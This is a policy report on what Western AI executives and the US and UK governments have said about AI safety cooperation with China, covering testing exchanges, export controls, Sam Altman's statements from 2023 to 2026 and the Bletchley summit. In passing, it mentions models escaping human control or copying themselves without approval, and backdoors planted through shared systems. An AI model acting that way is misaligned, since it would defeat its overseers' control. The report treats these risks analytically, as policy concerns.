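# What Western AI leaders and governments have said about safety cooperation with China

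## What safety cooperation with China can mean

Safety cooperation with China means any joint work between Western and Chinese governments, companies or researchers to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). It ranges from a declaration that ministers sign at a summit to limits on AI development that inspectors check on site. The United States and China build the world's most advanced AI systems, and each government treats AI as central to its rivalry with the other. But some of the dangers cross borders. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research organisation RAND, lists the spread of dangerous biotechnology, crises that begin when an autonomous weapon fails, and large accidents in economies that depend on AI.

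Since 2023, the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei) and Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) have taken public positions on safety cooperation with China, as have the US and UK governments, members of the US Congress and several former statesmen. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) recounts that AI first became a summit topic for the US and Chinese presidents in 2023, and that officials from the two countries held their first dedicated dialogue on it in Geneva in May 2024. Academic cooperation began well before these talks. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, although most of their papers have no foreign co-author.

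Bucknall and colleagues also describe the risks a government takes when it works on AI safety with a rival. The joint research may make AI systems more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways, and may help the rival catch up. It may also expose secrets about other technology, such as the weak points of a country's computer networks. A hostile partner may use its access to plant a backdoor, a hidden way into a shared system. How serious these risks are depends on what the two sides do together.

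### Six kinds of cooperation

Governments give away the least in a *shared declaration*, because they reveal only views they are happy to publish anyway and take on no joint work. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, for example, the United States, China and other governments agreed that many risks of AI are international and call for an international response.

In an *official dialogue*, representatives of the two governments meet to discuss AI. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set one up in September 2026, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it would cover both risks and benefits. Each side mainly learns how well the other understands the problem. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, sees some value in that. In *A Path Forward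 on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), he grants that American officials cannot simply believe a Chinese counterpart who claims to take a risk seriously, but he says conversation often reveals whether the other side has thought hard about that risk.

*Incident notification* requires an incident channel, an agreed line for one government to tell another about a dangerous AI event. Trump and Xi agreed on one at the same meeting. A government that uses it admits that a system in its country has failed, and may have to disclose what the system could do. The two governments have not published the rules on how much it must disclose, and Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what a notice would contain. Christopher LaRoche, a contributor to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical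 event for an attack, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

An *exchange of testing methods* is more technical. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, expected the new dialogue to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models", as ChinaTechNews.com reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sheehan would like the two countries to compare how they test whether a model can discover new pathogens or escape human control. Such a test contains a good description of the dangerous ability. RAND points out that a developer could use a test of cyberattack skills to train a model in those skills, and tests of whether a model can help with nuclear or biological weapons draw on knowledge that governments keep secret. A laboratory can therefore describe how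 it organises its testing without revealing much, but sharing the test questions and scoring may reveal a lot.

*Sharing alignment techniques* means handing over methods for making an AI system pursue what its developers intend and accept correction. Bucknall and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a technique that reliably lowers the risk of a system copying or improving itself without human approval. The recipient would learn how the technique works and perhaps how the giver trains its models.

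Under *verified limits*, both countries accept a restriction, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a single model, and each can check that the other complies. Inspectors in a data centre might see what hardware it holds, where that hardware is vulnerable and how the operators guard the building. A partner that helped design the checking equipment might build in a way to fake compliance. Negotiators have handled similar problems. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, but only with sensors whose resolution they had all agreed in advance.

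Partly for that reason, Bucknall and colleagues rate research on verification as one of the safer areas for work with a rival, safer than joint work on testing. Their rating does not cover whether any government would accept the limits, which is a separate and much harder political question. Still, the most ambitious kind of cooperation does not have to reveal the most. An inspector could confirm how many chips a company used without learning how its model works, whereas sharing an alignment technique hands over part of the know-how itself.

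### Why alignment techniques are the hardest to share

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, shows the problem. People rate a model's answers, and training then steers the model towards the kind of answer they rate highly. This makes the model less likely to do what its developer does not want, and it also makes the model a better product. Bucknall and colleagues cite the method as a safety technique that also improves performance. The method works regardless of whose wishes the raters express. RAND observes that it can train a model to respect freedom and equality or to follow the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party.

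Sheehan compares how much a technique improves safety with how much it improves capability. If it would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Sheehan argues, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. The figures are illustrative and have no unit, so suppose that "25 percent safer" means a quarter fewer serious failures per task. The United States would benefit from China adopting the technique, since some failures of Chinese models could do harm outside China, but the US lead would shrink slightly. With these numbers, Chinese adoption would look bad for the United States only to someone who thinks that nearly all the harm would stay in China, or that a 2 percent gain could decide the contest.

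Both numbers are hard to know in advance, and either could change after the technique has been shared. The 2 percent, for example, could grow. Researchers in interpretability, who study the inner workings of models, mainly hope to provide evidence that a system is safe. But in a few cases, according to RAND, their discoveries have inspired more efficient model designs, which are no safer but help developers who are short of chips.

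The 25 percent reduction in risk could also shrink, because people do more with a tool they trust. If each task is a quarter less likely to fail, total failures exceed their original level once the owner gives the model over a third more tasks of the same kind. RAND makes this argument by comparing safety measures to "seatbelts and brakes" that could help Chinese organisations drive faster. An army might use a somewhat safer but still unreliable system in a role where a mistake could start a crisis.

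RAND's argument draws on the history of the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from detonating without the proper codes. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both governments wanted to prevent accidental escalation, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets. The United States later declined to give PALs to Pakistan. RAND attributes this to a fear that firmer control over launch would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness, increasing the overall danger.

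*No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007) quotes a newspaper investigation by the reporters Sanger and Broad that gives other reasons for the refusal. They found that the George W. Bush administration considered the transfer after the September 11 attacks and decided that legal restrictions ruled it out. Some officials feared that the locks would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons; the same concern had stopped the Clinton administration from sharing PALs with China in the early 1990s. The Pakistanis suspected that an American device might contain a secret "kill switch". Many of the US government's nuclear experts had wanted to share the technology because they considered Pakistan's arsenal among the most vulnerable to terrorists.

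The passages that Lewis quotes don't mention readiness, so the Pakistani case supports the seatbelt argument less than RAND's version suggests. It more strongly supports two simpler worries, that sharing safety technology leaks knowledge and that a rival may not trust the technology it is given. A PAL was still probably easier to give away than an alignment technique would be, because the lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful, while a model that follows instructions more reliably can do more work for its owner.

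RAND considers one objection to holding back, that China's skilled researchers will probably discover most of the same methods anyway. It accepts that this is partly true but replies that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress at the leading laboratories becomes much faster. It prefers cooperation on less technical subjects, such as risk management, incident reporting and the "red lines" beyond which a model's abilities call for more caution. Sheehan considers technical exchange "delicate but doable" and would fall back on general approaches to testing if it proved too risky. Neither wants to withhold everything, but they disagree about whether anyone can tell beforehand that a technique will do much more for safety than for capability, and there is no agreed measure of either that could settle the question.

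### Export controls

In this debate, export controls are US rules that restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. Developers need very large numbers of these chips to train and run frontier models, the most capable models at a given date, so a shortage limits what Chinese companies can build and how many customers they can serve. Bucknall and colleagues note that the US government explicitly designed the controls to protect an American advantage in AI. Observers disagree about how well the controls work. Sheehan describes Chinese researchers as extremely inventive with far less computing power, and Asia Times (2026) reported a consensus among Chinese commentators that more curbs would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

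A company can favour both safety talks with China and export controls on chips without contradicting itself, and Amodei is the best-known advocate of doing so. The two sides can discuss accidents without having equal numbers of chips, and a developer with a secure lead can spend time on safety work without a rival overtaking it. AI developers also have a commercial reason to support controls, because they gain when Chinese competitors cannot buy chips, whereas chip makers lose sales. But a developer that supports controls may hesitate to share alignment techniques, because a discovery that lets developers manage with fewer chips would weaken those controls.

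Controls also affect the talks. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, judged in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) that the Chinese government was trying to prevent new controls. Sheehan warns against loosening controls in exchange for more safety work from China, arguing that a government that treats safety as a concession will do the work half-heartedly.

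### How to read a public position

Bessent's remarks during 2026 varied with the audience and the date. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports the Treasury Secretary's view in June. In early September, he went further at an event hosted by the conservative news site Breitbart. ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) quotes him as saying "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins. Less than two weeks later, he was working on the incident channel with Chinese officials. He made the November remarks about testing methods to the National Committee on US-China Relations, which promotes contact between the two countries. These positions are compatible, since a government can want to win a race and also want a warning line to its competitor. But someone who had read only the Breitbart remarks would hardly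 have expected the agreement that followed.

The speaker's power to act also matters. A chief executive can urge governments to negotiate with China without changing what the company does. If the same executive promised to send particular test results to a Chinese laboratory, outsiders could later check whether the results had arrived. If the speaker's business would gain from a proposal, the argument may still be right, but the commercial interest is a reason to look for support from people who do not share it.

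Officials' choice of verbs also matters. In November Bessent said that the two sides *had agreed* to set up a channel for incidents, but that the United States *expected* to exchange testing practices. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, listed the results of the September summit in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The list includes the channel and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", but not testing methods. The public record at that point therefore showed a joint commitment to incident notification, but only an American hope of exchanging testing methods.

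Finally, a speaker may be willing to talk to China but not to share anything with it. Declarations and dialogue require only talking. Cooperation on testing methods and alignment techniques requires sharing, and verified limits require a government to let a rival check what it is doing. Some proposals call for only limited sharing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. Talks without any sharing can still be useful. In RAND's reading of the PAL history, earlier contact between experts helped the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate, and the lack of it was an obstacle to cooperation with China and Pakistan.

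## What Sam Altman and other executives said in China and in Congress

Sam Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 and spoke to a conference in Beijing on 10 June. Very little changed in AI or at OpenAI in the 25 days between, so any difference in what he said about China was most likely due to the difference in audience. That makes these two appearances a fairer test of whether he adjusted his message to his audience than anything in the three years that followed.

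### Before the Senate

Most of the hearing concerned domestic rules. Altman asked for a federal agency to license the most capable models, safety tests that models must pass before release, and independent audits. Senators brought up China more often than he did. Chris Coons was concerned that the Chinese government wanted AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party, and Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned against a pause in development because America's adversaries were "moving ahead". According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Altman used the word "China" once in nearly three hours. Peter Welch had asked what might go wrong with a new regulator, and Altman replied that it might slow American industry until "China or somebody else makes faster progress".

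Altman did suggest a way to bring other countries under common rules. Richard Durbin had pointed out that an American agency could do nothing about systems built abroad. Altman answered that the United States should act first but that "we do need something global", and he cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites around the world. He argued that Washington could set standards that other countries would have to work with, because few companies can supply the advanced chips that developers need and the United States has power over those companies. He did not say so, but this plan only works if a country that refuses the standards risks losing the chips.

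Lindsey Graham then told Altman that a world body would never get this right unless it dealt with "the China part of it". Altman agreed that China was doing AI research. He said that some set of controls must "have global effect", but did not say whether the Chinese government should help write the rules.

The written version, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), does not name China. In it, Altman called for AI developed "with democratic values in mind" and for continued US leadership, and asked policymakers to consider global licensing and some form of intergovernmental oversight. A licensing system with inspectors would belong under verified limits. But China came up at the hearing as a country the rules would have to reach, and nobody proposed working with its researchers.

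### In Beijing

Altman opened the session on AI safety and alignment at a Beijing conference hosted by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute. He appeared by video link, to loud applause. Bloomberg News' *OpenAI's CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023) says China's science ministry and Beijing's city government support the institute. So Altman was speaking mostly to researchers, at the invitation of an institute close to the state.

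Altman mainly asked for help from China's scientists. "China has some of the best AI talent in the world," he said, and the difficulty of alignment "requires the best minds from around the world". He hoped that Chinese researchers would "make great contributions here", as TechHQ's *OpenAI calls for collaboration with China on AI regulations* quotes him. *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023), a report in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, says he also had a message for governments, again citing the IAEA and arguing that great powers have found ways to cooperate even in the most difficult times.

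Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023) gives the fullest account of Altman's proposals on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He wanted countries to agree on norms and standards through an inclusive process, and to build trust, in a verifiable way, that each was developing such systems safely. He conceded that this was ambitious. As an easier first step, he suggested that scientists share technical advances in AGI safety more widely, "while respecting intellectual property rights" in Synced's paraphrase.

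The norms would amount to a shared declaration, and the exchange between scientists would mean sharing alignment techniques. The word "verifiable" suggests a further step, verified limits, but he did not specify any.

It is unclear how much OpenAI itself would have shared. Altman gave two examples: the training that had made GPT-4, its newest model at the time, a safer and more helpful assistant, and "scalable oversight", in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. OpenAI had already published the basic method behind the first in 2022, and the second was still a research direction. The exception for intellectual property could also cover a lot. OpenAI had told the Senate that it shared the weights (the trained parameters) and source code of its most powerful models only with Microsoft, partly to protect its intellectual property.

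Altman also offered to open-source more models, which he presented as part of OpenAI's safety work. Bloomberg News noted that he gave no date and named no model. Given what the company had just told the Senate about its strongest systems, he presumably meant weaker ones.

Other Western AI figures also spoke at the conference. Geoffrey Hinton, who had recently left Google to speak about the dangers of AI, said he hoped young researchers would find a way to have superintelligent systems "without them taking control". Yann LeCun of Meta expected future systems to be controllable because people would set their goals. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell called on governments to regulate. According to ETCentric's *Altman Calls on China to Participate in Global AI Rulemaking*, Nvidia and Anthropic also sent speakers, as did the Chinese companies Baidu, Huawei and iFlytek, the last two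 of which were under US sanctions.

Some of these guests were warmer towards China than Altman, who complimented its talent. Global Times quotes Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, welcoming "Chinese wisdom and leadership" and calling China's voice on AI rules "really, really important". Global Times is a state newspaper, so it has every reason to pick out such lines.

The academy's chair, Zhang Hongjiang, gave a friendly but slightly cooler answer. Knight (2023), in Wired, quotes Zhang as saying that Altman was "doing humankind a service" by touring governments and institutions. Zhang expected more Chinese work on alignment, but called the subject tricky because "smarter models can actually make things safer". Anyone who believes that has less reason to accept limits on model capabilities.

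### What the 25 days show

Altman told both senators and Chinese researchers that AI needed international rules and that the IAEA was a precedent. He said similar things elsewhere in those weeks. Fortune (2023) quoted him in late May calling for "some global rules" on superintelligence and for treating it at least as seriously as nuclear material. In Seoul, the day before the Beijing address, he said that very powerful systems required global cooperation. His support for open-source models was not tailored to Chinese listeners either, since he had told the Senate that regulation should leave room for them.

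Altman did leave out different things for different audiences. He does not mention American leadership, democratic values or US power over chip suppliers in any of these reports from Beijing. In the Senate, he said nothing about sharing safety research with Chinese scientists. Press accounts are not full transcripts, so an omission from them is weaker evidence than a quotation, but a tactful speaker would have left out the same things. Talk of US power over chip suppliers would have sounded like a threat in Beijing, eight months after Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and many senators would have disliked the idea of sharing research.

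The two messages are compatible, since a government could use its control over chips to set global standards and also let its scientists exchange ideas with Chinese colleagues. But China's role differs between them. In the Senate version, American pressure brings China in, while in Beijing Altman described a process that China would help shape.

### From global rules to a coalition

By the summer of 2024, Altman was taking a harder line than he had in the Senate. In a Washington Post article on 25 July, he presented the future of AI as a contest between a democratic and an authoritarian vision. According to Fortune (2024), he warned that the American lead was "far from guaranteed", that China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and that authoritarian governments, if they took the lead, could force companies to hand over user data and could build new cyberweapons. He called for a US-led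 coalition of like-minded countries. His proposals included better cybersecurity, investment in infrastructure and new models for global governance, according to GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*. He no longer described China as a research partner, but he wrote that new governance norms would require the United States to engage with China and maintain a dialogue.

In an interview about the article, Altman complained that Washington was not showing "the level of seriousness that this warrants" (Axios, *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, 2024). A year earlier he had asked the government to take the risks of AI seriously, but his appeal was now mainly about competition with China.

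After Donald Trump's election that November, Altman posted that it was "critically important" for the United States to keep its lead in developing AI with democratic values. On 1 December he told Fox Business that the country needed the world's best AI infrastructure, that Trump would be "very good at that", and that "the United States and our allies need to lead this". The headline of Pringle (2024), *Sam Altman backs Donald Trump to help America defeat China*, names China, but none of the remarks quoted in the article does.

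On 8 May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate for a Commerce Committee hearing on how to win the AI race against China. Ted Cruz asked how far ahead the United States was, and Altman answered, "Not a huge amount of time." He also asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". In his prepared statement he said he wanted American-led AI built on democratic values to prevail over authoritarian AI. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.*, noted that Altman seldom mentioned AI safety, which he had mentioned dozens of times in 2023.

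Altman had already used the lines about leadership and democratic values in his first testimony. In 2023 he had also warned about slowing American industry, which he described as one of two dangers a new licensing agency should avoid. In 2025 he repeated the warning but was no longer pressing for the agency.

### Could China join the 2026 forum?

Altman spoke more admiringly of China in February 2026, during an AI summit in India. He told CNBC that Chinese technology companies' progress was "remarkable" and that they were "near the frontier" in some fields, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China's AI Rise 'Remarkable'* (2026). He also returned to his 2023 idea at the summit. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) quotes him as expecting that the world may need "something like an IAEA" that could respond quickly to changing circumstances.

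Altman set out the proposal in more detail in the Financial Times on 1 July 2026, shortly after the heads of the leading AI companies met G7 governments in France. He called for a US-led international forum that would set accepted standards and provide impartial analysis of AI systems' capabilities and risks. It would also make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". He wanted the forum to act as a check on AI companies, including his own, and to guard against commercial pressure towards "unsafe racing", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

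That condition for entry does not mention democracy or alliance, so as worded it would allow China to join. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had already said that the company would support a global governance body led by the United States with China as a member. He said this on 13 May, hours before Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). Read together, the two statements would give China access to the technology if it joined the body, accepted American leadership of it and obeyed the rules.

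This is much the same bargain as in May 2023, with the United States supplying something others want to those who accept its standards. The offer then was chips, whereas in 2026 Altman was offering the AI systems themselves, which may be a weaker inducement for a country whose own companies are near the frontier. He also cannot guarantee access, because Washington decides whether a Chinese company may use an American model. In June 2026 a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access had briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models. China was also pursuing its own diplomacy. Brookings (2026) describes it preparing to host the World Artificial Intelligence Conference within weeks of the G7 meeting and of the first session of a UN dialogue on AI. Chinese leaders may see little reason to accept a junior role in an American body when they can convene other countries themselves.

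The IAEA is a weaker model for the forum than it seems. The agency began work in 1957 and policed civilian nuclear energy while the United States and the Soviet Union kept building up their arsenals. It is a good precedent for two rivals jointly overseeing everyone else's use of a dangerous technology, but a poor one for rivals restraining each other. AI is also harder to inspect. SiliconANGLE points out that inspectors can physically examine an enrichment plant, whereas companies train frontier models in data centres where outsiders can observe very little. Until someone solves that problem, the forum could publish standards and perhaps exchange testing methods, but it could not enforce limits on American or Chinese laboratories.

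The table sets out Altman's statements in order. The last column gives the most that each would allow with China.

| Date | Venue | Audience | Words on China | Kind of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Senators drafting AI rules | "China or somebody else" may go faster | Verified limits, on US standards |
| 10 June 2023 | Beijing conference, by video | Chinese and foreign researchers | "Some of the best AI talent in the world" | Shared declaration; sharing alignment techniques |
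| 25 July 2024 | Washington Post | US policymakers and public | An authoritarian rival that aims to lead by 2030 | Official dialogue |
| 1 December 2024 | Fox Business | US business viewers | Not named in the quoted remarks | None proposed |
| 8 May 2025 | Senate Commerce Committee | Senators concerned with the race | US lead is "not a huge amount of time" | None reported |
| February 2026 | CNBC interview and summit, India | Investors; governments | "Remarkable" progress | Verified limits, if the IAEA model is meant literally |
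| 1 July 2026 | Financial Times | International readers | None reported; Lehane had named China as a possible member | Shared standards; perhaps exchange of testing methods |

### Elon Musk and Brad Smith

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and had recently founded an AI company, visited China shortly before the Beijing conference and met senior government officials. After returning, he said that they had discussed the risks of AI and the need for oversight, and that he understood China would start to regulate it. In a live online discussion in July 2023, he told two members of the House of Representatives, Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher, that the Chinese government was interested in a cooperative international framework. Altman, by contrast, did not mention his hopes for Chinese researchers in the Senate.

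But Musk's evidence was weak. Nobody else has publicly described what the officials told him, and China's internet regulator had published draft rules for services like ChatGPT in April, so China's plan to regulate AI was already public. Interest in an international framework commits a government to nothing beyond official dialogue. Musk also had much more at stake in China than Altman did, because Tesla makes cars in Shanghai and depends on the goodwill of the authorities there.

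Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, was not among the reported speakers in Beijing, but he had named the academy that hosted Altman there as one of the world's three front-runners in AI innovation. He sat beside Altman at the 2025 Senate hearing on the AI race, and in February 2026 he told CNBC that American companies should "worry a little bit" about the subsidies their Chinese competitors receive. Smith treated China's strength as a reason for vigilance, while Altman in Beijing had treated it as a reason to work together, so executives who think highly of Chinese AI can still favour different policies.

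A speaker from Anthropic went to Beijing in June 2023, and the company's CEO, Dario Amodei, testified in July to the same Senate subcommittee that had heard Altman.

### Audience, circumstances or commercial interest

Audience explains the contrast between May and June 2023 well, because so little else had changed. It explains less of what came later. Altman spoke to US senators in both 2023 and 2025, but he asked for a licensing agency in 2023 and asked not to be slowed down in 2025. Audience could still explain this if it includes what each committee wanted. Blumenthal had called the 2023 hearing to write rules for AI, Cruz chaired a 2025 hearing about beating China, and Altman told each committee something close to what it had met to hear. But the shift in what the committees wanted was itself a change in circumstances.

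China's progress in AI does not seem to explain the changes in Altman's statements well. When he spoke in Beijing, the Wall Street Journal, as cited by ETCentric, described China as one to two years behind in generative AI and reliant on American innovations. By May 2025 he thought the lead was small, and by February 2026 he saw Chinese companies near the frontier. If a shrinking lead had made him less willing to cooperate, his statements should have grown steadily colder. Instead, he brought up the IAEA again in the same week that he called Chinese progress remarkable. The coalition article also cannot have been a response to the Chinese company DeepSeek's January 2025 release, which alarmed Washington and prompted warnings from OpenAI, because the article appeared six months earlier.

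A strong rival may be more worth bargaining with, because rules that leave it out no longer cover the most capable models. That explanation fits 2026 but not May 2025, when Altman already believed the lead was short and offered no bargain.

Politics in Washington better fits the timing of these statements. Altman proposed licensing when senators were looking for ways to regulate, and he praised Trump's infrastructure plans within weeks of the election. OpenAI suggested a seat for China on the eve of a summit where the president was to talk to Xi. This timing does not make the views insincere, because a chief executive who wants a law or a treaty has to propose it when somebody might act on it.

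Commercial interest is harder to test as an explanation, because it would have predicted licensing, light regulation and an international forum equally well, so the order in which they came gives it no particular support. Licensing can protect established companies from newcomers. JD Vance had voiced that suspicion before becoming vice president, although Altman told the Senate that the rules should burden OpenAI and Google and spare small firms. In 2025 Altman cited the Chinese threat when asking for chips, energy and data centres, one day after OpenAI had announced the international expansion of its $500 billion Stargate data-centre project. In 2026 a forum that included China might bind cheaper competitors. DeepSeek was charging $0.28 per million input tokens (fragments of words) when OpenAI charged $1.75, so any rule that raised everyone's costs would hurt OpenAI's rivals more in proportion.

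Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's priorities shifted. Goldman reports that by the summer of 2024 half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left, and that by May 2025 nearly a fifth of the company worked in sales. The coalition article and the second Senate appearance both date from that period. The head of such a company would naturally talk less about safety and more about growth, but the political change came at the same time, so the dates don't show whether the company's priorities or politics explain what Altman said.

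Of Altman's statements up to July 2026, the Beijing address is the best evidence that he wanted cooperation for its own sake, because it is the hardest to explain by self-interest or Washington politics. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so he had no customers there to please, and he was calling for joint research while the US government was cutting off China's supply of advanced chips. He did, however, leave out any mention of American leadership or of using chip supplies as leverage.

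## The UK government and China since the 2023 Bletchley summit

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, invited China to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and China sent a vice minister. Unlike Altman, who could only urge governments to cooperate when he addressed the Beijing conference nearly five months earlier, Sunak could give them a text to sign and, as host, decide which meetings the Chinese delegation joined.

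### Why Sunak invited China

British ministers had argued for wide participation since July 2023, when Foreign Secretary James Cleverly chaired the UN Security Council's first discussion of AI. "We must involve and engage the widest coalition of international actors," Cleverly said, according to IET's *UN officials call for AI regulation during Security Council meeting*. The Chinese researcher Zeng Yi and a co-founder of Anthropic also spoke to the Council.

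A week before the summit, Sunak said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage every leading AI power. He wanted the summit to agree the first international statement on the nature of the risks, because countries could not work together on them without a shared understanding of the dangers. PoliticsHome quoted Matt Clifford, his representative for the summit, as wanting a conversation that included "some countries with whom we have profound differences".

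The government invited China to the summit despite its own warnings about the country. *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), a commentary from the London think tank Chatham House, notes that an official policy review that year had called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge". Britain had barred the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network, and with its allies had blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state for the 2021 attack on Microsoft's email software. The Independent mentioned a more recent source of tension, the arrest of a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act.

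Chatham House also saw ambition behind the invitation. Sunak wanted Britain to lead the world in AI regulation, and China already had detailed AI rules. Several G7 leaders were expected to stay away, so a Chinese delegation would make the summit more important. Sunak therefore had a political interest in China's attendance, but his stated reason for inviting China does not depend on that interest.

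Liz Truss, Rishi Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, wrote to ask him to withdraw China's invitation to the summit. She was "deeply disturbed" by it (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China*) and argued that the concerns that had led Britain to exclude Huawei should also have ruled out inviting China. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said the government's stance "smells of appeasement" and that engagement "only makes us look weak". But Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who had pressed for a tougher policy on China, called the invitation "broadly good news".

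Sunak admitted before the summit that he could not be completely certain China would attend. The US government had tightened its export controls on 17 October, and the next day Xi Jinping had announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed "unilateral coercive measures".

### What China signed at Bletchley

On the first day, Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, shared the stage with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. According to Reuters, Wu said China was willing to increase "dialogue and communication in AI safety", but added that all countries had equal rights to develop and use the technology. In *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, Henshall (2023) quotes Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who took the remark about equal rights as a reference to the chip controls.

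That day the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The signatories accepted that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They said the danger could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also agreed that developers of unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility to make them safe, including by testing them.

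The commitments are much weaker than the warning. The governments resolved to identify risks of shared concern, build a common scientific understanding of them and support an "internationally inclusive" research network. Each would write its own policies, collaborating "as appropriate" and allowing for different national laws. They agreed to no limits, deadlines or inspections, and did not promise to share tests or techniques. In terms of the six kinds of cooperation, this was a shared declaration with a promise of further dialogue.

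Sunak called the Bletchley Declaration the first international statement on the nature of these risks, which is defensible but easy to misread. The United States and China had already accepted general AI principles as members of the G20, a group of large economies that adopted "human-centered" AI principles in 2019, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The declaration was new because both governments recognized the risks of catastrophic harm and loss of control.

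### The second day

Sunak had planned the second day for a smaller group. Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden said "it might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions because "like-minded countries" would be working together in them. *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), the chair's statement from Sunak's meeting, lists ten governments, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as participants. It does not list China.

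They agreed to collaborate on testing new models before and after release. Governments would develop shared testing methods, exchange staff and, where safe, share test results with other countries where a model would be used. Sharing results would have given China little even if it had joined, because the leading American companies did not offer their models there. The shared methods and staff exchanges would have mattered more because, as RAND warned, tests can also serve as training material.

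Wu did take part on the second day, however. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not* (2023) reported that the Chinese science ministry confirmed that he attended a ministerial meeting, although Britain had not listed him and he was not in the group photograph. He may have joined the ministers' talks that Michelle Donelan, the British science secretary, was due to lead at the same time as Sunak's.

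It is unclear whether China refused the testing agreement or never had the chance to join it. Reuters wrote that China "did not back" the agreement and that its ministry would not explain why, which suggests a refusal. But the British government had said beforehand that the session was for like-minded countries, and the agreement's text describes cooperation between governments "with aligned interests". Britain had at least designed the agreement without China in mind.

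Afterwards, in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said of those who would not have invited China and those who thought it would never sign, "Both were wrong." China's signature proved the second group wrong, but it doesn't rebut Truss, who had not doubted that China would sign.

### The science report, Seoul and the network of institutes

China also stayed in a joint project that came out of Bletchley. Sunak had proposed an expert panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate science for governments. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), all the countries present welcomed a report on the state of AI science, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and advised by a panel of representatives from the participating countries.

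This became the International AI Safety Report. Zeng Yi, who had spoken at Cleverly's Security Council meeting, represented China on the advisory panel, and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao was a senior adviser. The report reviews mostly public research, so participants reveal little by taking part. But the report gives Chinese and Western experts an agreed account of what the evidence shows, which negotiators would need before they could discuss common tests or limits.

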